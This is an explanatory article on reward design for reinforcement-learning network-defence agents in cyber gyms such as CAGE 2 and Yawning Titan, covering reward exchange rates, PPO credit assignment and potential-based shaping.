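# Reward Design for Defensive Cyber Agents

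## How a defensive agent learns from a reward

A defensive cyber agent is a program that monitors a computer network, judges whether an intruder is present, and responds, for instance by deleting malware or rebuilding an infected machine. Researchers usually train these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one from a rule called the reward function, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. It starts with no information about networks or why a stolen password matters, so its designers must convey everything they want from it through the reward function. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more, many of them disastrous, so it happens in a cyber gym, a simulated or emulated network that nobody depends on. There, a blue agent defends the network, a red agent attacks it, and in some gyms green agents stand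 in for ordinary users.

### One incident, step by step

CAGE 2, one of the most popular gyms, simulates a company network that supports a factory. The run below is invented but follows the rules in the developer guide to the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a corrected release of that gym. The attacker already controls one office computer, User0, and the defender cannot evict it from there.

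In step 1 the attacker lists the other machines on the office subnet. No alert goes off. The blue agent does nothing and receives 0. In step 2 the attacker scans User1, another office computer, for services it might break into. The blue agent again does nothing and receives 0, and only afterwards does its view of User1 change to "scan detected". In step 3 the attacker exploits one of those services and gains limited access to User1. The blue agent is still waiting. It receives −0.1, the price of one compromised office computer for one step, and now it sees an exploit alert. (It might not have. The guide puts the chance of noticing most exploits at 95%.)

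In step 4, the blue agent tries to remove the attacker from User1. In the same step, the attacker escalates from limited access to root access (full administrator rights). Escalation takes precedence when these two actions conflict, so the removal fails and the agent receives another −0.1. The agent sees a code for "removal applied", which is the same whether or not the removal worked. In step 5, it restores User1 from a clean copy anyway. This evicts the attacker from the machine, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for the restore. By then, the attacker has scanned a server deeper in the network.

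This timing is typical. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the gym's attackers and found that they need at least three actions to gain access to a new machine, so the defender gets the first unambiguous sign in the fourth step. The −0.1 in step 3 is less certain. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who ran the challenge, describe a penalty that starts only at root access, which would mean no penalty in that step.

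### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a run like this as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the network is in some state $S_t$, the agent takes an action, a reward $R_t$ follows, and the network moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its aim is the highest possible expected return, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode at step $T$:

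$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the five steps above add up to −1.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, they add up to about −1.16, and a penalty fifty steps away is weighted at about 61%. The same project often uses both settings. For example, *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) defines the defender's goal with no discount, then trains the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$.

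Le and Stadler also described the state of CAGE 2, which includes, for every machine, how far the attacker has got, which services are running, and which of them the attacker knows about. This gives on the order of $10^{39}$ states. The blue agent sees only an observation of four bits per machine, which records scans, exploits and its own removals. A decision process with this restriction is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

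The restriction changes what a good policy looks like. A clean network and a network with an undetected intruder can produce the same observation, so the best an agent can do is act on a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything it has seen and done so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

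The sum is the probability that the network has moved into state $s'$, and the factor in front measures how well $s'$ explains the agent's latest observation.

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the attacker has just exploited User1 at 50%, and no alert arrives. If alerts catch 95% of exploits and never fire without one, its estimate drops to just under 5%. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) considered much lower detection rates realistic. They used 50% for an attacker adding a user account, 15% for adding a process, and 5% for opening a new session. At a 5% detection rate, the missing alert lowers the agent's estimate only to about 49%. An agent trained at the 95% rate would be far too confident at the 5% rate that a missing alert meant no exploit.

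An exact belief over $10^{39}$ states is infeasible to compute, so Le and Stadler kept a sample of possible states, ran them forward in the simulator, and kept only the outcomes that reproduced the observed alerts. Over 100-step episodes, their agent averaged −11.56 against an attacker that wanders through the network, while CARDIFF, the top entry on the public leaderboard, had scored −16.6. The gap was much smaller against an attacker that heads straight for its target (−12.82 against −13.76), and it disappeared in 30-step episodes. This pattern fits the idea that tracking a hidden attacker helps most when its route is hard to guess, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

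### How PPO changes the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual training algorithm in this field. It trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The critic predicts the return that the actor will collect from a given point.

In each round of training, the actor plays a batch of episodes, picking actions at random according to its current probabilities. Le and Stadler used 400 rounds of 100 episodes, or four million steps. For each step, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the return the critic had predicted. The difference is the advantage. If the critic predicted −5 and the agent went on to collect −3, the advantage is +2, and PPO makes that action more probable in that situation. If the agent had collected −8, the action would become less probable. The agent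 can learn even though every reward in CAGE 2 is zero or negative, because PPO updates the actor according to how the return compares with the prediction.

Large updates on the strength of one batch tend to wreck a policy, so PPO limits them. For each action taken, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 10% and turned out well gains nothing further from being pushed past 12% in that round. An action that turned out badly gets the same treatment at 8%.

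PPO does not identify which action improved the outcome. If an episode goes better than predicted, PPO makes the useless removal in step 4 more probable along with the restoration that worked, and it needs many more episodes to distinguish the two. Some of the experiments discussed below also use a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. A DQN depends just as heavily on the reward.

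### The gyms

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) introduced Yawning Titan, the simpler of the two gyms that matter most here. Yawning Titan represents a network as a graph of machines and the links between them, without modelling operating systems or passwords. Experimenters can give the network almost any shape. *Less is more?* (2025) and *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) both use a row of nodes. The red agent enters at one fixed node and can spread only from nodes it already holds, and its attacks never fail. In the version that Bates and colleagues used, the red agent attacks 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while the blue agent can scan the network, restore a node and, in some experiments, place a decoy. Their networks have between 2 and 50 nodes.

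CAGE 2 is a good deal richer. It has 13 hosts, that is, machines on the network, in three subnets:

- five office computers in the user subnet
- three servers in the enterprise subnet, plus the defender's own machine
- three hosts and the critical operational server in the operational subnet

Le and Stadler count 11 hosts because they leave out User0 and the defender's machine. The blue agent has 145 actions. Two of these, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from applying eleven kinds of action (analyse, remove, restore and eight kinds of decoy) to each of the 13 hosts. The red agent follows fixed rules. "B-line" has the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server, "Meander" explores each subnet before moving on, and "Sleep" does nothing. Published accounts differ on which agent moves first within a step. Red does in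 Bates and colleagues' account, and blue does in Le and Stadler's.

Ordinary users play a small part in the agent's training. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), the CAGE scenario description includes a green team, representing these users, whose normal activity causes false alerts. In the later CAGE 4, several blue agents defend a larger network together. Its green agents do work that the defenders can interrupt, and they occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message.

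The original CAGE 2 code had bugs that affected reward. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the compromise penalty, that exploits on some hosts were hidden from the defender far more often than intended, and that one decoy was mislabelled as another. Agents trained on the original code therefore learned from a somewhat different reward than the published one. Emerson and colleagues released a repaired version and MiniCAGE, a lightweight rewrite that ran roughly 15 to 950 times faster in their tests. To check the rewrite, they ran three scripted defenders against two attackers in both environments, and the scores matched almost perfectly. This check is weaker than the match suggests, because scripted defenders do not search for exploitable flaws as a learning agent does. MiniCAGE also merges the decoys into one action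 per host, although Bates and colleagues describe its action space as unchanged.

### Multi-stage attacks

The attack on User1 began a longer attack. Kiely and colleagues divide a successful CAGE 2 attack into five stages: find the hosts on a subnet, find the services on a host, exploit one, escalate to root access, and disrupt the target. Firewalls separate the subnets, so the attacker has to repeat the middle stages on one machine after another. B-line moves from User1 or User2 to the server Enterprise1, or from User3 or User4 to Enterprise0. From either of those servers it moves to Enterprise2, from which it can reach the operational server.

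Security staff describe such sequences using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as initial access, credential access (stealing passwords or other credentials), lateral movement (moving from machine to machine) and exfiltration (removing data). Its techniques are ways of achieving those aims, such as phishing for initial access. The catalogue also lists the kinds of log in which each technique leaves traces. Oesch and colleagues used those lists to build a more realistic observation for a CAGE 2 agent, with detectors that each have their own probability of raising an alert.

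CAGE 2 covers the middle of an intrusion, as ATT&CK describes it, and one possible ending. The attacker already has initial access when the episode starts. No red action takes data out of the network, so a reward built on the gym's events cannot account for data theft.

### Small policies and language-model agents

The agents described so far are small. A neural network with 52 inputs (four bits for each of 13 hosts), two layers of 64 units and 145 outputs has about 17,000 adjustable weights. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues trained a somewhat larger one, with two layers of 256 units, for 500,000 steps on a modified 16-host version of CAGE 2 in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026). Such a policy maps a fixed list of bits to a fixed list of actions, so it cannot read a log file or explain itself. Changing the size of the defended network usually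 means training again from scratch.

A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text, some of it about security. It can read an alert in words, write a query to search the logs, and call a tool that isolates a machine or resets an account. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) brings such agents to CAGE 4. Their standard of good defence comes partly from pretraining and partly from written instructions, and a reward may be used only in later training or as a score. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, see an advantage in the small policies here, because they learn from interaction alone and so do not inherit human assumptions, which attackers routinely exploit. The drawback is that nothing corrects a mistake in the reward. Most experiments on reward design concern the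 small policies.

### Why defence is harder to score than a game

Reinforcement learning became known for its success at games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. Bates and colleagues point out that network defence has no state in which the defender has won. The attacker can always come back, or may never have left. Hicks and colleagues note that some intruders stay in a network for months or years before they act, whereas a CAGE 2 episode stops after 30, 50 or 100 steps. The reward does not penalise an agent that would have lost the operational server at step 101.

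On a real network, most steps are also uneventful, and an agent learns little from a long run of identical rewards. CAGE 2 avoids this by giving the attacker a foothold at the start of every episode. A related difficulty is that the score alone cannot distinguish preventing an attack from not being attacked. A blue agent that does nothing scores 0, the highest score the gym allows, against CAGE 2's Sleep attacker, which also does nothing. A defender that stops a determined attacker at the first machine can at best match that score.

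The simulator computes penalties from the network's true state, so in the incident above the agent would have received the −0.1 in step 3 even without the exploit alert. A real network provides no such score. Its defenders may rebuild a machine and never learn whether the alert was genuine, or miss an intrusion and hear about it months later from someone else.

Even a complete record of events would not determine how to score them. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) describes a defender with two conflicting goals: to keep services useful to clients and to limit the harm from attacks. Restoring a server limits the harm but makes the server unavailable in the meantime. Someone has to decide how much downtime a clean machine is worth and express that as a number in the reward function.

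## What the numbers in a typical reward assume

In CAGE 2, rebuilding a machine costs the defender 1 point, whichever machine it is and whoever was using it. The rest of the reward is just as brief. Kiely and colleagues give it as a single line, which the gym computes at every step:

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I$$

$H$ is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root access, and $S$ is the number of servers. $B$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server, an action called "impact" in the gym. Subtracting 1 from $H$ leaves out User0, the attacker's permanent foothold. Mujtaba and colleagues still used this formula in 2026, and they interpreted the restore penalty as a penalty for one step of interrupted service.

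### Exchange rates in CAGE 2

The formula adds these penalties together, so it fixes how much of one harm an agent should accept to avoid another. One impact carries the same penalty as 10 restores, 10 steps of one compromised server, or 100 steps of one compromised office computer. One restore carries the same penalty as one step of a compromised server or 10 steps of a compromised office computer.

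It seems reasonable to penalise stopping the factory far more than losing a laptop. Other penalties are harder to defend. The penalty when an attacker disrupts the operational server is ten times the penalty when the defender takes the same server offline to rebuild it. The four office computers that count towards the reward together add at most 0.4 per step, so losing the whole office subnet brings a smaller penalty than losing one server. Analysing a machine, removing malware and placing a decoy carry no penalty. Kiely and colleagues explain why each term is in the formula but do not justify the term's size.

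The total also doesn't show which events produced it. A score of −17 could come from seventeen restores with no machine ever lost, or from one impact and seven steps with a server under the attacker's control.

Discounting also changes the relative weight of these penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalties for 100 steps with one compromised office computer add up to about 6.3 points instead of 10. Even if the attacker kept that computer forever, the discounted penalties would total only 10 points, the same as the penalty for one immediate impact.

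### When it pays to leave the intruder alone

Suppose that at step 93 of a 100-step episode the attacker has root access on User1 and on no other host that affects the reward. Eight rewards remain, so the agent loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 points if it leaves User1 alone. Restoring User1 loses 1 point, even if the attacker never comes back. The agent therefore scores 0.2 points higher by doing nothing.

This assumes that the attacker stays on User1. From there it can reach the server Enterprise1, and the defender would lose another 4 points if the attacker held root access on that server for the last four steps. If restoring User1 would have prevented that, doing nothing is better only when the chance of it happening is below 0.2/4, or 5%.

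The gym's 52-bit observation does not include the step number, so an agent that sees only those bits cannot tell when it has reached step 93. But the same arithmetic applies earlier in the episode. If only the office-computer penalty counts, a restore has to keep the machine clean for ten steps to make up for the 1 point it loses. The attacker still has User0, and it may already know which services User1 runs. If it regains root access three steps after the restore, the defender has lost 1 point to avoid losing 0.3. The main reason to restore an office computer in CAGE 2 is therefore to protect the servers behind it.

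Leaving User1 compromised can be good defence if the machine holds nothing sensitive, its routes to the servers are blocked, and someone needs it until the end of the day. It is bad defence if the machine stores passwords or customer records, which an attacker could steal without any penalty in CAGE 2, or if the only reason to leave it is that the episode is about to end. The CAGE 2 reward is the same in all of these cases. Mujtaba and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a similar case, in which an agent avoids downtime by not restoring a compromised machine and so risks a data leak.

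### Pricing disruption by its effect on users

A flat penalty for every restore is a crude measure of disruption. The later *CAGE Challenge 4* comes from TTCP, a defence research partnership between five English-speaking countries, and scores disruption more directly. Its defenders lose points when a green agent cannot do its work or reach a service, and also when the attacker completes an impact. A restore takes five steps, and any green agent that tries to work on the machine during those steps adds to the penalty.

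The penalties depend on the part of the network and the phase of a military mission. In the headquarters network, the penalty is 1 for failed local work and 3 for an impact. In one operational zone, during the phase when its mission is active, both penalties are 10, so the penalty when one user cannot work because the defender is rebuilding a machine is the same as for a successful attack. In CAGE 2, by contrast, the penalty for a restore is a tenth of the penalty for an impact.

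Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts 1 point for every restore, which the published tables do not list. A comment in the code describes this as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, so the same downtime can count twice. The deduction made up 41.4% of the total loss of KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. It also accounted for 40.3 points of the 50.89-point gap between KEEP and the other defender, H-MARL Expert.

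If a defender orders a restore while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order but still deducts the point for restoring. KEEP normally checks whether it is busy before it acts. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, its score fell by 99.58 points per episode, almost entirely because of penalties for restores it ordered while busy. An agent learns the relative weights in the code, which have differed from the published ones in both CAGE 2 and CAGE 4.

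### Yawning Titan's defaults

The default reward in Yawning Titan rests on quite different judgements. Bates and colleagues list its main values in their 2026 study, alongside a simplified reward that they built for their own experiments:

| | CAGE 2 | Yawning Titan default | Simplified reward in Bates and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a machine | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Isolate a machine | no such action | −10 | not used |
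| Set up a decoy | 0 | −8 (a new deceptive node) | −0.25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Compromise, per step | −0.1 per host, −1 per server | −1 per node, only when more than 30% of nodes are compromised | −1 per node |

In Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating a machine is ten times the penalty for restoring one, and reconnecting it has no penalty. This makes sense if the machine is useful only while connected, like a mail server. But isolation is easy to undo, unlike a rebuild, so one could equally argue that restoring should have the larger penalty. The listed penalty also applies to the act of isolating, regardless of how long the machine stays disconnected.

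Deception carries no penalty in CAGE 2, but in Yawning Titan its penalty is eight times that of a restore. The actions differ somewhat, since in CAGE 2 the agent puts a fake service on an existing machine and in Yawning Titan it adds a whole fake node. In their simplified reward, Bates and colleagues gave a decoy a smaller penalty than a restore, reasoning that briefly disturbing one service is less disruptive than rebuilding a machine. They describe the exact figure as arbitrary.

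The 30% threshold sets how much loss is tolerable. In a 50-node network, the attacker can hold 15 nodes without penalty, and on a literal reading of the rule, the sixteenth brings a penalty of 16 points per step. An agent that does nothing while the attacker holds 15 nodes earns 0.5 per step, or 50 points over 100 steps. If it restores one of them, it loses 1 point and forgoes the 0.5 it would have earned by waiting. Some organisations may well be able to tolerate a few infected machines, but this rule counts every node equally, so the 15 could include the most important one.

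*Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, from Dstl, the British defence laboratory behind the gym, includes optional rewards for losing the game and for surviving to the last step. Both are set to 0, so losing outright adds nothing to the default penalty.

The agent does earn reward for prevention. Making a node less vulnerable subtracts 0.5 from the reward and adds four times the reduction in vulnerability, which is measured on a scale that runs up to 1. A reduction of 0.25 therefore earns a net 0.5, the same as doing nothing, and only larger reductions earn more.

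Bates and colleagues call the Yawning Titan values "arbitrary" and say their magnitudes have no clear justification. A designer can change them in a configuration file, but researchers who keep the defaults also adopt these judgements about isolation, decoys and acceptable loss.

### What happens when the numbers change

In theory, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the exchange rates and the best policy unchanged. Changing one penalty relative to the others can change which policy is best. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tried both kinds of change in CAGE 2.

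They retrained CARDIFF, the leaderboard's top entry, after two bug fixes to the gym. The fixes alone lowered its score by about 2.2 points over 100 steps against B-line. For each version of the reward, they trained 15 agents from scratch for 75,000 episodes each, then tested them over 1,000 episodes. The agents learned from the altered reward, but the gym also recorded the original one, so all the scores were on the same scale.

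The table gives average scores over 100 steps. The "break-even" column, derived from the rewards, shows how many steps a restored office computer must stay clean for the restore to make up for its penalty, if nothing else is happening and later rewards are not discounted.

| Training reward | Values replacing 0, −0.1, −1 and −10 | Break-even (steps) | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
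|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, −0.1, −1, −10 | 10 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| Divided by ten | 0, −0.01, −0.1, −1 | 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| Multiplied by ten | 0, −1, −10, −100 | 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Scaled unevenly | 0, −0.1, −10, −100 | 100 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Small positive reward | +0.1, −0.1, −1, −10 | 5.5 | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| Large positive reward | +1, −0.1, −1, −10 | 1.8 | −15.85 | −17.21 |

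Against B-line, changing the size of the penalties made no significant difference to the final score. But agents with larger penalties improved faster in the first 10,000 episodes, and those with smaller penalties took much longer to catch up.

Against Meander, two of the changes were very damaging. Uneven scaling made the penalty for one restore equal to the penalty for leaving an office computer compromised for 100 steps, which is the whole episode. An agent trained on that reward has little reason to restore an office computer for its own sake. Between the 50-step and 100-step tests, these agents lost about 0.52 points per step on the original scale, compared with 0.16 for agents trained on the original reward. Giving up all four office computers would lose 0.4 points per step. The scores are therefore consistent with this explanation, but it is an inference because the study does not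 report which machines the agents lost.

Dividing every penalty by ten did almost the same damage, although it left the exchange rates, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. The agents failed to find that policy. Bates and colleagues suggest that the small, infrequent penalties gave too weak a signal to learn from efficiently. They also kept the same training settings throughout, and settings that suit penalties of up to 10 may not suit penalties of up to 1. A poor score alone therefore does not show whether the exchange rates are bad or the scale is wrong.

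The positive rewards replaced the 0 that the defender would otherwise have received on steps with no penalty. This made a clean network more valuable and shortened the break-even time from 10 steps to 5.5 or 1.8, but scores barely changed. The improvement against B-line was at most about half a point, which Bates and colleagues describe as not statistically significant, and the two bug fixes had a much larger effect. They also checked whether agents would learn to avoid looking for intruders in order to keep collecting the bonus, and found that the agents did not. An agent gains nothing by not looking in CAGE 2, because the reward depends on the network's true state, but it could gain if the reward were computed from alerts.

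The last experiment added curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent cannot yet predict. A neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and the size of its error becomes the bonus. Bates and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary reward a weight of 0.9. Scores worsened to −18.13 against B-line and −18.97 against Meander, and varied more from episode to episode. Foley and colleagues had earlier found that curiosity helped against B-line. Bates and colleagues suggest that the bug fixes and CARDIFF's built-in rule for choosing decoys had since left less for a curious agent to discover.

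The 2026 study by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis calls these earlier results inconclusive, partly because those experiments scored every agent with the original CAGE 2 reward. The objection is fair, since an agent trained on different exchange rates may defend the network in a way that the original formula undervalues. Still, the collapse against Meander is too large to ignore and shows that the reward magnitudes need testing against more than one attacker.

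### Letting a language model choose the numbers

If experts cannot justify their reward values, a language model might at least produce alternatives quickly. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025). They used Cyberwheel, a simulator in which the defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the simulator and a file of reward values supplied by security experts. They told it to act as an expert in cyber operations and asked how to make the defender "more proactive". They used a similar prompt to ask for a more aggressive attacker, and also obtained values for a stealthy one.

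The first answer for the defender, "proactive-v1", turned the experts' penalty of 20 for placing a decoy into a reward of 20. The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys still cost something, and called the result "proactive-v2". Recurring amounts apply again at every later step:

| Defender's action | Expert baseline | Proactive-v1 | Proactive-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 recurring | −5, then −1 recurring |
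| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 recurring | −5, then −0.5 recurring |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 recurring | −10 |

The defender's total reward also includes a value for each attacker action, which counts against the defender when the action hits a real machine and in its favour when it hits a decoy. The experts set this value at 1 for a simple network scan and 50 for the final impact. For the aggressive attacker, Claude raised these values to 5 and 150 and added recurring amounts. For the stealthy attacker, it lowered them to 0.5 and 15, with recurring amounts of 3 and 50.

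An obvious weakness of Proactive-v1 is that it rewards a decoy whether or not the attacker ever touches it. A decoy placed in the first step of a 100-step episode earns about 220 points by the end, more than four times the experts' value for an impact. Agents trained on this reward placed decoys in 39.5% of their actions with the aggressive values and 35.1% with the stealthy ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues judged the defenders by how long they delayed the attacker's first impact. In 95% of test episodes, the attacker needed more than this many steps:

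| Defender's reward | Baseline attacker values | Stealthy values | Aggressive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Proactive-v1 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive-v2 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Proactive-v2 did best with the stealthy and aggressive values, and the experts' reward did best with the baseline values. Proactive-v1 did not do best with any of the three, despite its many decoys. These differences are uncertain because each figure comes from 50 episodes and so depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

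The attacker was also the same throughout. It followed a fixed script, and Mukherjee and colleagues confirm that its behaviour did not change noticeably between the three versions. Only the numbers given to the defender changed, so the table compares nine reward functions against one attacker. This undermines their suggestion that a defender should switch to proactive-v2 when it meets a stealthy or aggressive attacker, because the defender in this experiment would have had no difference in behaviour to recognise.

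Using Claude still required expert judgement. Experts wrote the values it started from. The researchers chose the word "proactive", saw that the first answer rewarded the agent for placing decoys, and asked for another. They also chose delay before the first impact as the test. Claude received no information about what a decoy costs to run or how much damage an impact does, so its numbers are no better founded than the experts'. It does make candidate rewards easy to produce, which is useful if someone then trains agents on them and measures the results against something other than the reward.

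## Credit assignment when the harm comes late

An agent learns little from even a well-chosen penalty unless it can connect the penalty with the decision that caused it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. It is easy when a restore action brings a 1-point penalty in the same step, but hard when an ignored alert leads to a disrupted server dozens of actions later.

### A missed alert at step 5, a penalty at step 80

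Suppose that an exploit alert appears at step 5 of a CAGE 2 episode and the agent does nothing. The attacker moves slowly and disrupts the operational server at step 80, which brings a penalty of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that penalty counts towards the return from step 5 with a weight of

$$0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$$

so the return falls by about 4.7 points. That is still a strong signal, but PPO rarely learns from the whole return. The return also contains every other reward from those 75 steps, most of them unrelated to the alert, which makes it a very noisy measure of one decision.

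Most versions of PPO reduce this noise with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which leans on the critic's predictions. At each step, GAE measures how far the outcome differed from the prediction:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction. The advantage of an action is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

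The setting $\lambda$, usually 0.95, controls how far ahead the sum reaches. The penalty at step 80 therefore affects the advantage at step 5 directly with a weight of only

$$(0.99 \times 0.95)^{75} = 0.9405^{75} \approx 0.01$$

| Steps between action and penalty | Weight in the return | Direct weight in the advantage | Direct effect of a 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −9.4 |
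| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −5.4 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.22 | −2.2 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.01 | −0.1 |

A direct effect of 0.1 is no more than the penalty for one compromised office computer for one step. The other 4.6 points have to come from the critic's value estimates. Over many episodes, the critic learns that returns are low once the attacker is close to the operational server, then once the attacker holds an enterprise server, and eventually after an ignored exploit alert. From then on, $V$ drops between steps 5 and 6, and PPO makes waiting less probable even without the direct effect of the penalty. The direct weights fade over roughly 17 steps, so it takes several rounds of training for the low estimates to spread back to the ignored alert.

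This depends on the critic's input. If the alert is still visible at step 6, the critic can learn to predict a lower return. If the exploit raised no alert, a critic that receives only the current observation predicts an average of the compromised and clean cases. Raising $\lambda$ makes the agent less dependent on the critic but also brings back the noise from the steps in between. The direct weight is 0.22 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and the full 0.47 at $\lambda = 1$.

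### How long a step lasts

A common rule of thumb puts an agent's horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. If each step lasts 30 seconds, that is 50 minutes. A penalty one day away, or 2,880 steps, has a weight of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. A three-week horizon would require $\gamma \approx 0.99998$, and the critic would have to predict the sum of about 60,000 rewards. Even then, a stealthy intruder could easily wait longer than three weeks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hour-long steps would extend the horizon to about four days, but the agent could then act only once an hour.

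Hicks and colleagues point out that the discount factor and a fixed episode length are usually applied as if every step took the same amount of time. Real defensive actions take seconds, minutes or longer, and they overlap with each other and with the attack. Hicks and colleagues recommend that gyms model these durations explicitly, and cite R3ACE, a continuous-time simulator, as an example. Its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

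CAGE 4 does give actions a duration. A restore takes five steps, removing malware takes three, and analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two. An exploit by the attacker takes four. Rice and colleagues found that the training code for KEEP skips an agent while it is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to its next decision. The consequences of a restore are therefore credited first to the agent's next action. The code also discounts once per decision instead of once per step, so a penalty after twenty consecutive restores, which take 100 steps, keeps 82% of its weight instead of 37%.

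Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch on four random seeds, once with this rule and once without it. Agents trained without it chose an action at every step and received each reward immediately. On all four seeds, these agents were well ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 updates onwards, by 63 to 460 points. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because removing the rule also exposed the agents to penalties for restores that the simulator discarded. It does show that a detail of credit assignment missing from the released training recipe can matter as much as the reward values.

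Late alerts cause a different error. If an exploit happens at step 5 and its alert arrives at step 20, the agent receives penalties for 15 steps in which it had no reason to act. PPO makes its actions in those steps less likely anyway. Over enough episodes, the agent can learn how dangerous quiet periods are on average, but not which ones are dangerous.

Several events can also fall within one step. Bates and colleagues describe a step that begins with two compromised nodes. The attacker compromises a third, the defender restores it before the step ends, and the reward and observation both show two. The agent therefore can't tell this step from one in which no new compromise occurred. If the attacker copied a password file before the node was restored, the reward does not reflect that either.

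### Potential-based shaping

One remedy is to give the agent earlier feedback. For instance, a designer could add a bonus for evicting the attacker from an office computer, so that the agent doesn't have to wait to see whether a server is compromised. But the agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of defending the network.

This example adds a bonus of 2 points per eviction to the CAGE 2 reward. The attacker needs three steps to retake an office computer, and the agent restores it in the fourth. The last column uses a different kind of extra reward, explained below, with no discounting.

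| Event | CAGE 2 reward | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares (two steps) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker takes the machine | −0.1 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent restores it | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −1.1 | +2 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, each loop earns a net 0.9 points. Training would therefore favour an agent that lets the attacker back in 25 times in a 100-step episode, which scores +22.5, over one that keeps the attacker out with penalty-free decoys, which scores 0.

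In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that rates how good each state is. At every step, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. In the example, $\Phi$ is 0 when the machine is clean and −2 when the attacker holds it. The agent still gets 2 points for an eviction, but it has already lost 2 points when the attacker got in. The loop now costs 1.1 points, exactly as it did without shaping, and 25 loops score −27.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses 1.98 points when the attacker gets in, and the 2 points for the eviction one step later are worth 1.98 at that moment, so they still cancel.

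The same thing happens over a whole episode. When the discounted terms are added up, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

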